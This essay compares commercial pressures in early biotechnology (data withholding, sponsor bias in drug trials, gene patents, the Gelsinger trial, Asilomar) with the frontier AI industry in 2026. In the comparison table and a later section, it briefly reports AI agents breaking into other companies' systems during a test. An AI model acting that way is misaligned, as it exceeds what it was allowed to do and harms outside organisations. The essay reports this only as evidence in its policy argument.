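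Industry was rarely the main reason geneticists gave for secrecy. American Scientist's *Sharing in Science* reports that about 30% had withheld results from other academics before publication. Among those who had, 67% said protecting their own ability to publish was very important, 75% said the same of protecting their students' ability to publish, and only 21% said the same of honouring agreements with industry sponsors. Scientists competed for credit long before most of them had any prospect of owning shares, and the moon scientists Mitroff interviewed were secretive too.

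But scientists may not notice how much commercial interests affect them. In the 2000 survey, 44% of geneticists and 32% of other life scientists had withheld data in some way. According to HealthDay's *Secrecy Becoming Common in Scientific Research*, those who had withheld data were more likely to have ties to industry beyond research funding. Consulting for a company or owning part of it might make a scientist more secretive, or secretive people might be more drawn to business.

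Secrecy harmed people starting their careers. *Data withholding and the next generation of scientists* describes a 2003 survey of 1,077 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, mostly in the life sciences. Of these, 23% had been refused access to something behind a published paper, and about half said that withholding had slowed their research. Only 8% admitted refusing such a request, which may be because a few senior scientists receive most of the requests, though some trainees may also have forgotten their own refusals.

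*Codifying Collegiality* notes that biologists continued to describe sharing as a professional ideal, so Merton's norm survived even though many people broke it. Commercial habits also spread beyond scientists with industry funding. American Medical News (2009) reports that among life scientists without such funding, the share who had applied for patents rose from 35% in 1995 to 43% in 2006. If industry money changed what everyone in a department considered normal, comparing funded scientists with unfunded ones would understate its effect.

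### Sponsors tend to get good results

*Scope and impact of financial conflicts of interest in biomedical research* (Bekelman, Li and Gross, 2003) combined eight papers covering 1,140 original studies. Industry-sponsored studies were more likely to reach conclusions that favoured industry, with an odds ratio of 3.6.

The odds are the number of studies that favour a sponsor divided by the number that don't. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 279 trials funded only by industry favoured its product and 24 didn't, so the odds were 11.6 to 1. Among trials funded jointly by industry and others, 85 did and 21 didn't, so the odds were about 4 to 1. The odds ratio is 11.6 divided by 4, or 2.9, although the share of favourable trials differed only modestly, at 92% and 80%.

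If half of independent studies favoured a product, an odds ratio of 3.6 would imply that 78% of sponsored studies did. The ratio therefore doesn't mean that sponsored studies are 3.6 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion.

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a larger review from 2017, covered 75 papers about drug and device studies. It found that sponsored studies reached favourable conclusions 34% more often than others, so if half of independent studies did so, 67% of sponsored ones would. The association is weaker than the one found in 2003, but much of the apparent drop from 3.6 to 1.34 comes from a change of measure, since the 2017 review compared shares directly.

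Industry-sponsored studies did about as well as others on the usual checks of quality, and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often. A sponsor can also get favourable results without doing anything wrong in a trial, by testing only its most promising drugs or comparing them with weak alternatives.

*Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) combined studies that compared trials within the same meta-analysis, which address the same medical question. Across 2,725 trials, it found no statistically significant association between commercial funding and the size of the treatment's reported effect. But in studies that assessed the risk that funders had influenced a trial, the trials at high risk exaggerated the effect by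 12% on average.

The two reviews can both be right, because Cochrane mostly counted favourable verdicts, while Nejstgaard and colleagues measured the size of the reported benefits. A small exaggeration can turn an inconclusive result into a favourable one. The question isn't settled, though. The same researchers also helped assemble a database of 4,936 trials. Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues report in *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials* that, in a preliminary analysis of about a fifth of the database, commercially funded trials exaggerated effects by 10%.

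The closest thing to causal evidence comes from the economist Tamar Oostrom's *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (2024), which compared trials that tested exactly the same combinations of antidepressants or antipsychotics but had different funders. For example, Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, funded 14 trials comparing it with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of three trials with other funding.

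On average, the drugs appeared 49% more effective in trials sponsored by their manufacturer or marketer. Sponsors couldn't have got this result by choosing weaker competitors, because the trials being compared tested each drug against the same competitor. Trials with different funders also had similar patients, doses and lengths. Differences that Oostrom couldn't observe might explain part of the gap, but most of it came from selective publication.

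Suppose two drugs are equally good, and the company that makes one of them runs ten trials comparing them. By chance, its drug wins five and loses five. If the company publishes all five wins and only one loss, its drug has won 83% of the published trials. The company's choice of what to publish gives doctors a badly distorted picture, even if every published result is accurate and every researcher ran the trials honestly.

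### What happens when someone owns a discovery

Murray and Stern's *Do formal intellectual property rights hinder the free flow of scientific knowledge* (2007) tested whether patents discourage other scientists from building on a discovery. Biologists often publish a finding and apply for a patent on it at about the same time, but the Patent Office may take years to decide. US applications were secret while they were pending, so other scientists could treat the finding as free to use until the patent was granted.

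The study followed 169 papers with matching patents and compared them with unpatented papers from the same journal. Suppose annual citations to a patented paper fall from ten to eight after the grant, while citations to similar unpatented papers fall from ten to nine. Age explains one of the two lost citations, and the patent probably explains the other. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of any quality differences that existed from the start. By this measure, citations fell by 9% to 17% after a grant, and the decline grew over time.

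Noonan (2009), writing on a blog for patent lawyers, argued that the study showed how little patents hinder academic research. He has a professional interest in patents, but citations are an imperfect measure of research. A scientist who fears a lawsuit might use a patented method without citing the paper, in which case the patent would reduce citations more than it reduces research.

The economist Heidi Williams used another accident of timing, from the race around 2000 between the company Celera and the publicly funded Human Genome Project to sequence human DNA. Celera let academics look at its data but restricted redistribution and charged companies for commercial use. Its restrictions on a gene ended once the public project had also sequenced it, which happened within two years. Celera therefore controlled some genes for a short time, while others were unrestricted from the beginning.

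Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, found that Celera's control reduced later research and product development on the genes it held by 20% to 30%. Because Celera might have got to the less interesting genes first, Williams also followed individual genes over time to see whether research on them increased once they became free. The gap lasted long after Celera had lost control, probably because scientists had already built up knowledge and tools for the genes that were free earlier.

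Celera's control rested mainly on contracts and its database, so its case doesn't show that gene patents hold back science. In a 2019 paper, Bhaven Sampat and Williams tested the effect of gene patents themselves by comparing genes in successful patent applications with genes in unsuccessful ones. They also made use of differences in how lenient patent examiners are. Applicants can't choose their examiner, so getting a lenient one is largely luck. They found that patents had no important effect on later research or product development.

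A 2005 survey by John Walsh, Charlene Cho and Wesley Cohen fits this result. Only about 1% of academic biomedical researchers said that someone else's patent had delayed a project by more than a month, and most never checked for patents at all. But other scientists turned down nearly a fifth of their requests for materials. Researchers can ignore a patent until someone sues them, but they can't do an experiment without the materials it requires. Patents also require inventors to describe their inventions publicly. The evidence that restricting access slowed research is therefore considerably better than the evidence that patents did.

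### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

Jesse Gelsinger was an 18-year-old from Arizona with a rare liver disorder that stops the body from clearing ammonia properly. His case was mild, and he controlled it with diet and medicine. In September 1999 he volunteered for a gene-therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania that was meant to test safety and wasn't expected to cure him. Doctors injected a modified cold virus carrying a working copy of the gene into an artery leading to his liver. His immune system reacted violently, and he died four days later.

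James Wilson directed the university's gene-therapy institute and had helped develop the treatment. He had also founded a company, Genovo, which paid the institute more than $4 million a year for rights to its discoveries. Wilson held up to 30% of the company, and the university had a smaller stake. When another company bought Genovo in 2000, Wilson's shares were reportedly worth $13.5 million and the university's $1.4 million.

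Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspectors found serious faults in the trial. Gelsinger's ammonia level just before treatment had been above the limit in the trial's plan. The researchers had not promptly reported serious side effects in earlier patients, and the consent form didn't mention that monkeys had died after a similar treatment. The FDA stopped the institute's human trials in January 2000.

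The Justice Department later alleged that the researchers had misled regulators and review boards about the trial's safety. In 2005 the university and a children's hospital in Washington together paid about $1 million to settle without admitting wrongdoing, and Wilson accepted limits on his work with human subjects until 2010. Gelsinger's family had also sued and settled in 2000 for an undisclosed sum.

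No investigation established that the money caused any of these failures. Wilson has strongly denied that it influenced him, and other doctors recruited and treated the patients. He also had a scientist's ordinary reasons to want the treatment to work. After Gelsinger's death, NIH found that researchers in similar trials had promptly reported only 39 of 691 serious adverse events. Poor reporting was evidently common in the field, though many of those researchers may have had company ties too.

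The case led to tighter rules. In 2000, the American Society of Gene Therapy said that researchers who choose patients, obtain their consent or manage their treatment must not own shares in a company sponsoring the trial. The next year, the Association of American Medical Colleges advised that people with a significant financial interest in a human trial should not normally run it. Government agencies also began checking gene-therapy trials more closely.

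The gene-therapy society's rule might not have applied to Wilson, who didn't select or treat the patients himself. Disclosure alone hadn't prevented the failures. The consent form Gelsinger signed had stated that Wilson, Genovo and the university had a financial interest in a successful outcome.

### Did disclosure rules change conduct?

Sheldon Krimsky and colleagues found that 34% of the papers they examined from 1992 had a lead or final author with a financial interest in the research, and almost none of the papers mentioned it. Scientific American's *The Ties That Bind* reports that only two of the 14 journals they studied required authors to disclose such interests at the time.

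Federal rules issued in 1995 required scientists with grants from NIH and related agencies to tell their universities about relevant financial interests worth more than $10,000 a year or 5% of a company. The universities had to tell the government only that they had found a conflict and dealt with it. In 1998 the FDA began requiring companies to report payments above $25,000 to researchers in their trials, but only when the companies applied for approval, after patients had been exposed to the trials' risks.

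Issues in Science and Technology reports that universities risked little by enforcing the rules loosely, and that penalties for failing to disclose were almost always discretionary. Of the 100 universities with the most NIH funding in 1998, only 12% had a specific limit on how long scientists could delay publication. Most American research universities later adopted limits, usually of less than six months. In 2011 the government lowered the disclosure threshold to $5,000 and required universities to make conflicts of interest in federally funded research public.

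These disclosure rules made financial ties much more visible, but there is little evidence that they reduced them. The limbic's *Under the influence* reports on a study of cancer trials up to 2025. The share of trials with authors who consulted for the company involved rose from 52.5% to 61.5% between the study's first two periods, then fell to 59.1%. The study shows that researchers were willing to keep these ties when they were public, but it can't show that disclosure failed, because part of the rise may come from authors reporting ties they would previously have left out.

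Disclosure can even make advice worse. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt disclosure gave them permission. The people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for the exaggeration. Readers of a medical paper know more than people guessing about coins, and Oostrom cites some evidence that doctors discount trials funded by drug companies.

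Banning industry ties had a clearer effect on how common they were. NIH relaxed its rules on outside work by its own scientists in 1995, and some senior staff earned more than $100,000 from companies over the following years. After newspapers and Congress took an interest, NIH banned consulting for drug and biotechnology companies in 2005. Campbell and others later found that the share of NIH scientists with industry ties fell from about half to a third, and they detected no loss of research output. Most of the scientists thought the rules were too strict.

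Researchers can also disclose what they plan to test. In 2005 leading medical journals began refusing to publish trials whose organisers hadn't registered them in advance. Registration makes it harder for a company to hide a trial that goes badly, because anyone can see that it took place. Oostrom found that the advantage of sponsored drugs was significantly smaller after the requirement began, and smaller in registered trials than in unregistered ones. Other attitudes and rules changed in the same years, so registration may not explain the whole drop. But it addressed the main cause of the bias, which was that companies could choose which trials to publish. Disclosing an author's shares doesn't restrict that choice.

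## How far the biotechnology comparison holds

Paul Berg, who led the organisers of the 1975 Asilomar meeting, argued in *Nature* in 2008 that it succeeded partly because most recombinant DNA researchers worked in public institutions and so could meet and voice their opinions (Quartz, *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics*). He urged publicly funded scientists to settle the rules for a new technology with the public as early as possible. Once company scientists "begin to dominate the research enterprise, it will simply be too late," he warned (quoted in Katja Grace, *The Asilomar Conference*, 2015). By that standard it is already too late for AI, because companies employ most of the people who build frontier models.

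### Did it matter who employed the scientists?

Berg's claim is about agreeing on rules. Companies seem to have been good at obeying them. Berg told Grace that industry followed the NIH guidelines more closely than almost any university, although nobody could force it to. Companies had neighbours who might have picketed a careless laboratory, and they could afford safer buildings. David Baltimore, another organiser, also told her that everyone in industry complied. Both men had helped write the rules and had reason to remember them as a success, and outsiders had little way to check whether companies complied. Still, the best-known breach happened at a university, during the race to clone insulin.

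Berg's argument is stronger on reaching agreement, because companies had little to lose in 1975. He recalled that for the first five or ten years most corporate laboratories had nobody who knew how to use the technique. The scientists with the most at stake were academics, and self-interest affected them too. Berg and others noticed that people tended to consider their own experiments safe and other people's risky. Robert Pollack, whose phone call to Berg had started the controversy, admitted that he would probably have explained away his worries if they had threatened his own work.

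University research wasn't free of commerce either, since Stanford applied for the gene-cloning patent. But academic colleagues could make a scientist uncomfortable about making money. Yi reports that in 1976, after public criticism from other researchers, Stanley Cohen told Stanford's licensing office he wouldn't object if the university dropped the patent.

The field was also small. The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace quotes, wrote in 2003 that a voluntary consensus had become far harder to reach because there were many more researchers and commercial pressure had intensified competition. Since the field and the money grew together, it's hard to tell which matters more.

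Many Asilomar veterans came to share Berg's worry. Berg and Singer (1995) wrote in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that universities' new ties with industry made it harder to maintain "openness and trust" in basic research. Krieger (2000) reported in *Genetic researchers cite specter of profits* that participants at a reunion in 2000 warned about the pressure on researchers to compete and on companies to earn profits. According to Blue and Hogan (2024) in *Getting democracy wrong*, the participants concluded that the original model no longer suited the field, partly because commercial conflicts of interest had undermined scientists' claim to govern themselves.

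AI researchers have tried to repeat Asilomar. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, held a meeting at the same conference centre. The meeting produced 23 principles for AI, which thousands of people signed, including Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk. One principle was that developers should cooperate so that nobody cut corners on safety. People who worked for companies could evidently agree on principles, but these required very little of them, whereas the biologists had specified air locks and listed experiments that nobody should do. When the institute asked in March 2023 for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, no leading lab announced one.

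The 2026 petition, signed by more than 1,000 people, suggests that company researchers can still voice an opinion together. But a professor who joined the 1974 moratorium could stop her own experiments, whereas an AI researcher has to persuade her employer to stop. Universities also weren't selling competing products, so their scientists could agree to pause with little fear of a lawsuit like the one that followed the AI executives' public agreement on pacing.

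In a 2011 interview, Berg also credited money with ending Congress's interest in banning recombinant DNA research. He said that what changed the picture was "the founding of Genentech and the first phase stock issue". The dates only partly fit, because the main bills had failed by the end of 1978, almost two years before Genentech sold shares to the public. The company's founding and its success with insulin may have helped to defeat them, but so may evidence from those years indicating that weakened bacteria were safe.

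### The two fields side by side

| | Recombinant DNA and early biotechnology | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital needed | $100,000 paid for Genentech's first work on insulin | Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on infrastructure and compute in one quarter |
| Who employed the researchers | Mostly universities and government laboratories | Mostly companies |
| Did norms come before large profits? | Largely. The main rules date from 1975 and 1976, and the first great fortune from 1980 | Partly. Many labs began with ideals of openness, but wrote their safety frameworks after chatbots had begun to sell |
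| Patents or secrecy | Patents, which require inventors to publish the method, plus some trade secrets | Mostly secrecy |
| Public funding as a lever | Strong, because NIH could withdraw grants | Weak, because private capital pays for the work |
| Approval before sale | Required for drugs | No general requirement in the United States |
| Who bears the harm of an accident | Laboratory workers first, then neighbours, and later patients | Customers, and often strangers, such as the companies that OpenAI's agents broke into |

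The difference in public funding is especially important. NIH could punish a careless professor without a new law or a court case, and it lost no income by doing so. The nearest equivalents for OpenAI and Anthropic are the cloud companies, which could in principle refuse to rent computers to a careless lab. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft would lose revenue if they refused, and their shares in the lab might lose value.

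### How much more money is involved

Genentech's IPO raised about $35 million in October 1980, or roughly $140 million in 2026 dollars, as American consumer prices have risen almost fourfold since then. Anthropic's IPO raised $81.3 billion, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $105b offering* (2026), whose headline gives the sum in Singapore dollars. That is almost 600 times Genentech's inflation-adjusted total.

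The founders' fortunes differ by much less. Herbert Boyer's $66 million stake would be about $260 million in today's money, while a typical Anthropic founder's was worth about $20 billion at the IPO price, nearly 80 times as much. Boyer's stake was already enough to change a scientist's life, so Anthropic's founders probably feel far less than 80 times the temptation he did. Larger investment may matter more because of what it obliges a company to do than because it makes founders richer.

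Comparing one company with another can also mislead, because Genentech was only the first of many biotechnology firms. Gary Pisano of Harvard Business School wrote in 2006 that the industry had attracted more than $300 billion since Genentech's founding 30 years earlier. Because much of it arrived in the later years, that might be $500 billion to $600 billion in 2026 dollars, which averages up to $20 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together raised roughly $350 billion in 2026, at least about 18 times the biotechnology industry's average yearly rate. This comparison leaves out the established drug companies in one sector and Google, Meta and SpaceXAI in the other. But the gap between the sectors is clearly far smaller than the gap between the two IPOs.

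### Why biotechnology investors could wait

In *Science Business* (2006), Pisano showed that investors supported biotechnology through decades of poor results. The industry's sales grew quickly, but its total profits stayed close to zero, and without Amgen, its most successful company, it would have lost money overall. A long wait for profit therefore doesn't have to make companies rush products to market. But drug companies couldn't have sold their products early anyway, because they had to complete trials first.

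Investors could tolerate the wait partly because they paid in stages. Suppose a drug needs three trials that cost $20 million, $60 million and $200 million, with a 60%, 30% and 60% chance of success. Only about 11% of such drugs would pass all three. An investor who committed the full $280 million at the start would usually lose it. One who pays for each trial only after the previous one succeeds can expect to spend:

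$20 million + (0.6 × $60 million) + (0.6 × 0.3 × $200 million) = $92 million

Stopping a project is therefore ordinary in drug development. A company that abandons a drug because of side effects disappoints its shareholders, but they knew that most drugs fail. AI labs have some staged funding too, such as the part of Amazon's investment in OpenAI that depended on milestones. But most of Anthropic's compute commitments fall due whether or not its next model is safe enough to release. A lab could cancel a dangerous model more easily if its contracts also let it reduce the amount of compute it had agreed to buy.

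Each stage of funding also depends on different results in the two industries. A biotechnology company gets its next payment by producing evidence that a drug works without unacceptable harm, whereas an AI lab usually attracts money through growing sales or more capable models. Both arrangements can tempt people to exaggerate, but the drug company still has to test its drug in a trial.

Pisano didn't think this system suited science well. Drug research requires specialists in different fields to share what they learn over many years. Small biotechnology companies guarded their discoveries even though investors didn't demand early profits, and many of those investors wanted to sell their shares within a few years. A frontier lab can solve part of this problem by employing all the specialists itself, but what they learn together then stays inside the company.

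### Cloning and genome editing

If profit weakens restraint, restraint should last longer where there is little money to be made. Human reproductive cloning seems to fit. Nobody has credibly reported a cloned baby in the almost 30 years since February 1997, when scientists announced the birth of Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. By contrast, the recombinant DNA moratorium lasted about seven months, though its organisers always meant it to be temporary.

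But there are other good explanations. Cloning works badly. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, and the Chinese team that in 2018 announced the first monkeys cloned by the same method implanted 79 embryos to get two healthy animals. A doctor who tried this with women would cause many miscarriages and probably some severe disabilities. Dozens of countries also ban human cloning, and most people find it repugnant.

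Pet cloning helps separate these explanations. It uses the same basic technique as human cloning would and is also inefficient, yet companies sell cloned dogs for about $50,000 each. People will evidently pay for cloning when the law allows it and they don't find it repugnant. The small profit in human cloning may therefore be partly a result of restraint, and can't fully explain that restraint.

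Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos, so that the resulting children can pass the changes on. Berg and Singer wrote in 1995 that many scientists thought nobody should consider it without indisputable medical benefits and complete assurance of safety. Demand has been limited because most couples at risk of passing on a disease can screen their embryos instead. In 2015, after new editing tools had made the idea practical, Berg helped organise another meeting in the style of Asilomar. An international summit that December concluded that it would be irresponsible to go ahead with heritable editing yet.

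Three years later He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to try to make them resistant to HIV. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The court said he had sought both fame and profit. Fame seems the more likely motive, since few clinics could have legally sold such a service. His experiment shows that one person can break a norm even without a large market for the result. The condemnation suggests that other scientists still supported the norm.

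He needed only a modest laboratory, whereas training a frontier model takes so many chips that only a few companies can do it. The scale of investment could therefore make a secret breach harder in AI than in genetics, and an agreement would need far fewer participants. These advantages may not last, since open-weight models are close behind the best closed ones.

Commercial interests sometimes supported restraint in genome editing. In March 2015 Edward Lanphier, who ran the gene-editing company Sangamo BioSciences, and four co-authors called in *Nature* for scientists to stop editing human embryos. They feared a public outcry could hold back treatments that edit only a patient's own cells, which were Sangamo's business. In 2025 an industry association joined two scientific societies in calling for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing. Companies can easily support a ban on unprofitable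 work that threatens their main product. Similarly, an AI lab may find it much easier to block instructions for biological weapons than to hold back its next model.

The incentives in genome editing may now be changing. In late 2025 Preventive, a San Francisco company, announced that it had raised about $30 million to research heritable editing and said it would not go ahead unless the technique proved safe. If investors come to expect a large market, genome editing will be a better test of how profit affects restraint than human cloning has been.

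### Where the comparison breaks down

Drug makers earn nothing from a new drug until regulators accept that it is safe and works. A large part of the capital in biotechnology therefore pays for testing. Joseph DiMasi and colleagues estimated in 2016 that companies spend about $1.4 billion for each drug that reaches the market, including spending on failures, and that nearly 70% of this goes to human trials. Critics think the total is too high, but they don't dispute that trials are a major expense.

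Suppose a product could earn $1 billion a year but needs another $100 million of safety tests. A drug company has to pay for the tests before it can sell the product. An AI lab can usually skip the least informative tests, or even some important ones, and start selling sooner. More capital can therefore produce more evidence of safety in medicine but mainly more capable models in AI. Any conclusion from biotechnology that private investment is compatible with safety has to account for the law that made testing profitable.

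Approval rules also give a company that must show good results more reason to hide bad ones, as drug sponsors did when they published their trials selectively. Rules about sales can also miss harm that happens during testing. OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems during a test, and Jesse Gelsinger died in a trial of a treatment that was not yet on sale. AI may therefore need something like both the 1976 laboratory rules and drug approval.

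Laboratory rules work best when accidents are small. Grace gives the example of organisms that would escape about once a month, and precautions that halve the risk. The precautions prevent half the harm if each escape gives people a brief stomach ache, but they delay the disaster by only about a month if the first escape would destroy civilisation. She also notes that the weakened bacteria were hardier than scientists believed at the time. Preventing an irreversible AI accident, such as the theft of a dangerous model's weights, would require much more reliable containment.

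Luck also explains much of Asilomar's good record. Grace concludes that the original dangers were probably almost non-existent, so nobody had to choose between safety and a profitable industry. Grace is unsure whether the scientists would have halted much of their field if it had looked seriously dangerous. In AI, the incidents of 2026 have given labs reason to tighten their precautions just as the commercial stakes are rising.

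AI researchers may have more power over their employers than biologists had, because few biologists in the 1970s worked for the companies that wanted to sell recombinant DNA products. But a biologist who disliked Genentech could do similar work at a university, as its competitors at Harvard and UCSF did. The $100,000 behind Genentech's first insulin work equals less than $600,000 today, an ordinary sum for a research grant. An AI researcher who leaves the industry in protest can't train a frontier model with that amount. She can bargain well inside a lab or move to a rival, but she has to give up part of her research to leave commercial AI.

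### The people Asilomar left out

Other critics reject Asilomar as a model even where biotechnology and AI are alike. Blue and Hogan argue that it let the people developing a technology decide which of its risks deserved discussion. They draw on the scholar Benjamin Hurlbut, who holds that society should shape technologies around a shared idea of the public good rather than leave this to people who stand to profit. They think the 2017 AI principles repeated the mistake, because experts, including industry leaders, defined the problem at an invitation-only meeting before the public had a say.

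Members of the public did have questions in 1975. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the debate in Germany and the United States, describes a letter that Kenneth Quade, of Pembine, Wisconsin, wrote to Berg shortly before the Asilomar meeting, asking about the moral and political implications of genetic engineering. After the meeting, the American debate shifted from whether people should alter human nature to accidental releases and how to regulate research.

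The historian Susan Wright gives a harsher account in *Spineless again*, published by the campaign group Biosafety Now. She says the organisers had to exclude "the most fundamental questions about future military, industrial, and medical applications" because the meeting's purpose was to support voluntary controls run by NIH. Berg and Singer agree that the organisers deliberately left out ethics, but say that time was short and the applications were still too speculative. That defence is weak for industrial uses, since Stanford had already applied for its patent.

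The narrow agenda did let scientists settle on detailed precautions in under four days. They might never have agreed on who should own the technology or whether to alter human beings. Journalists made up about 15% of the participants, and Berg thought their presence kept the meeting from looking secretive. But they could only report a discussion whose subject the organisers had chosen.

Alexander Capron, the lawyer and ethicist who organised the 2000 reunion, returned to the problem after Chinese scientists edited human embryos in 2015. In an article excerpted by the Genetic Literacy Project, he argued that a group dominated by scientists was "too self-interested and unrepresentative" to decide such broad questions. He thought experts should clarify the issues and leave policy to a more democratic process.

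Cambridge, Massachusetts, had already shown that review by laypeople could work. Before adopting its 1977 rules, the city set up a review board of mostly nonscientists, which could have recommended a permanent ban instead. One city is limited evidence, and laypeople judging frontier AI would depend heavily on what companies chose to tell them. But the board's members had no laboratory or shares to protect, so they could consider a longer delay without losing anything themselves.

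The organisers of the fiftieth-anniversary meeting in February 2025 took some of this criticism seriously. They invited a broader group and put AI and biological weapons on the agenda, according to the Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference*. But the conference had no grants to withdraw from anyone who ignored its advice.
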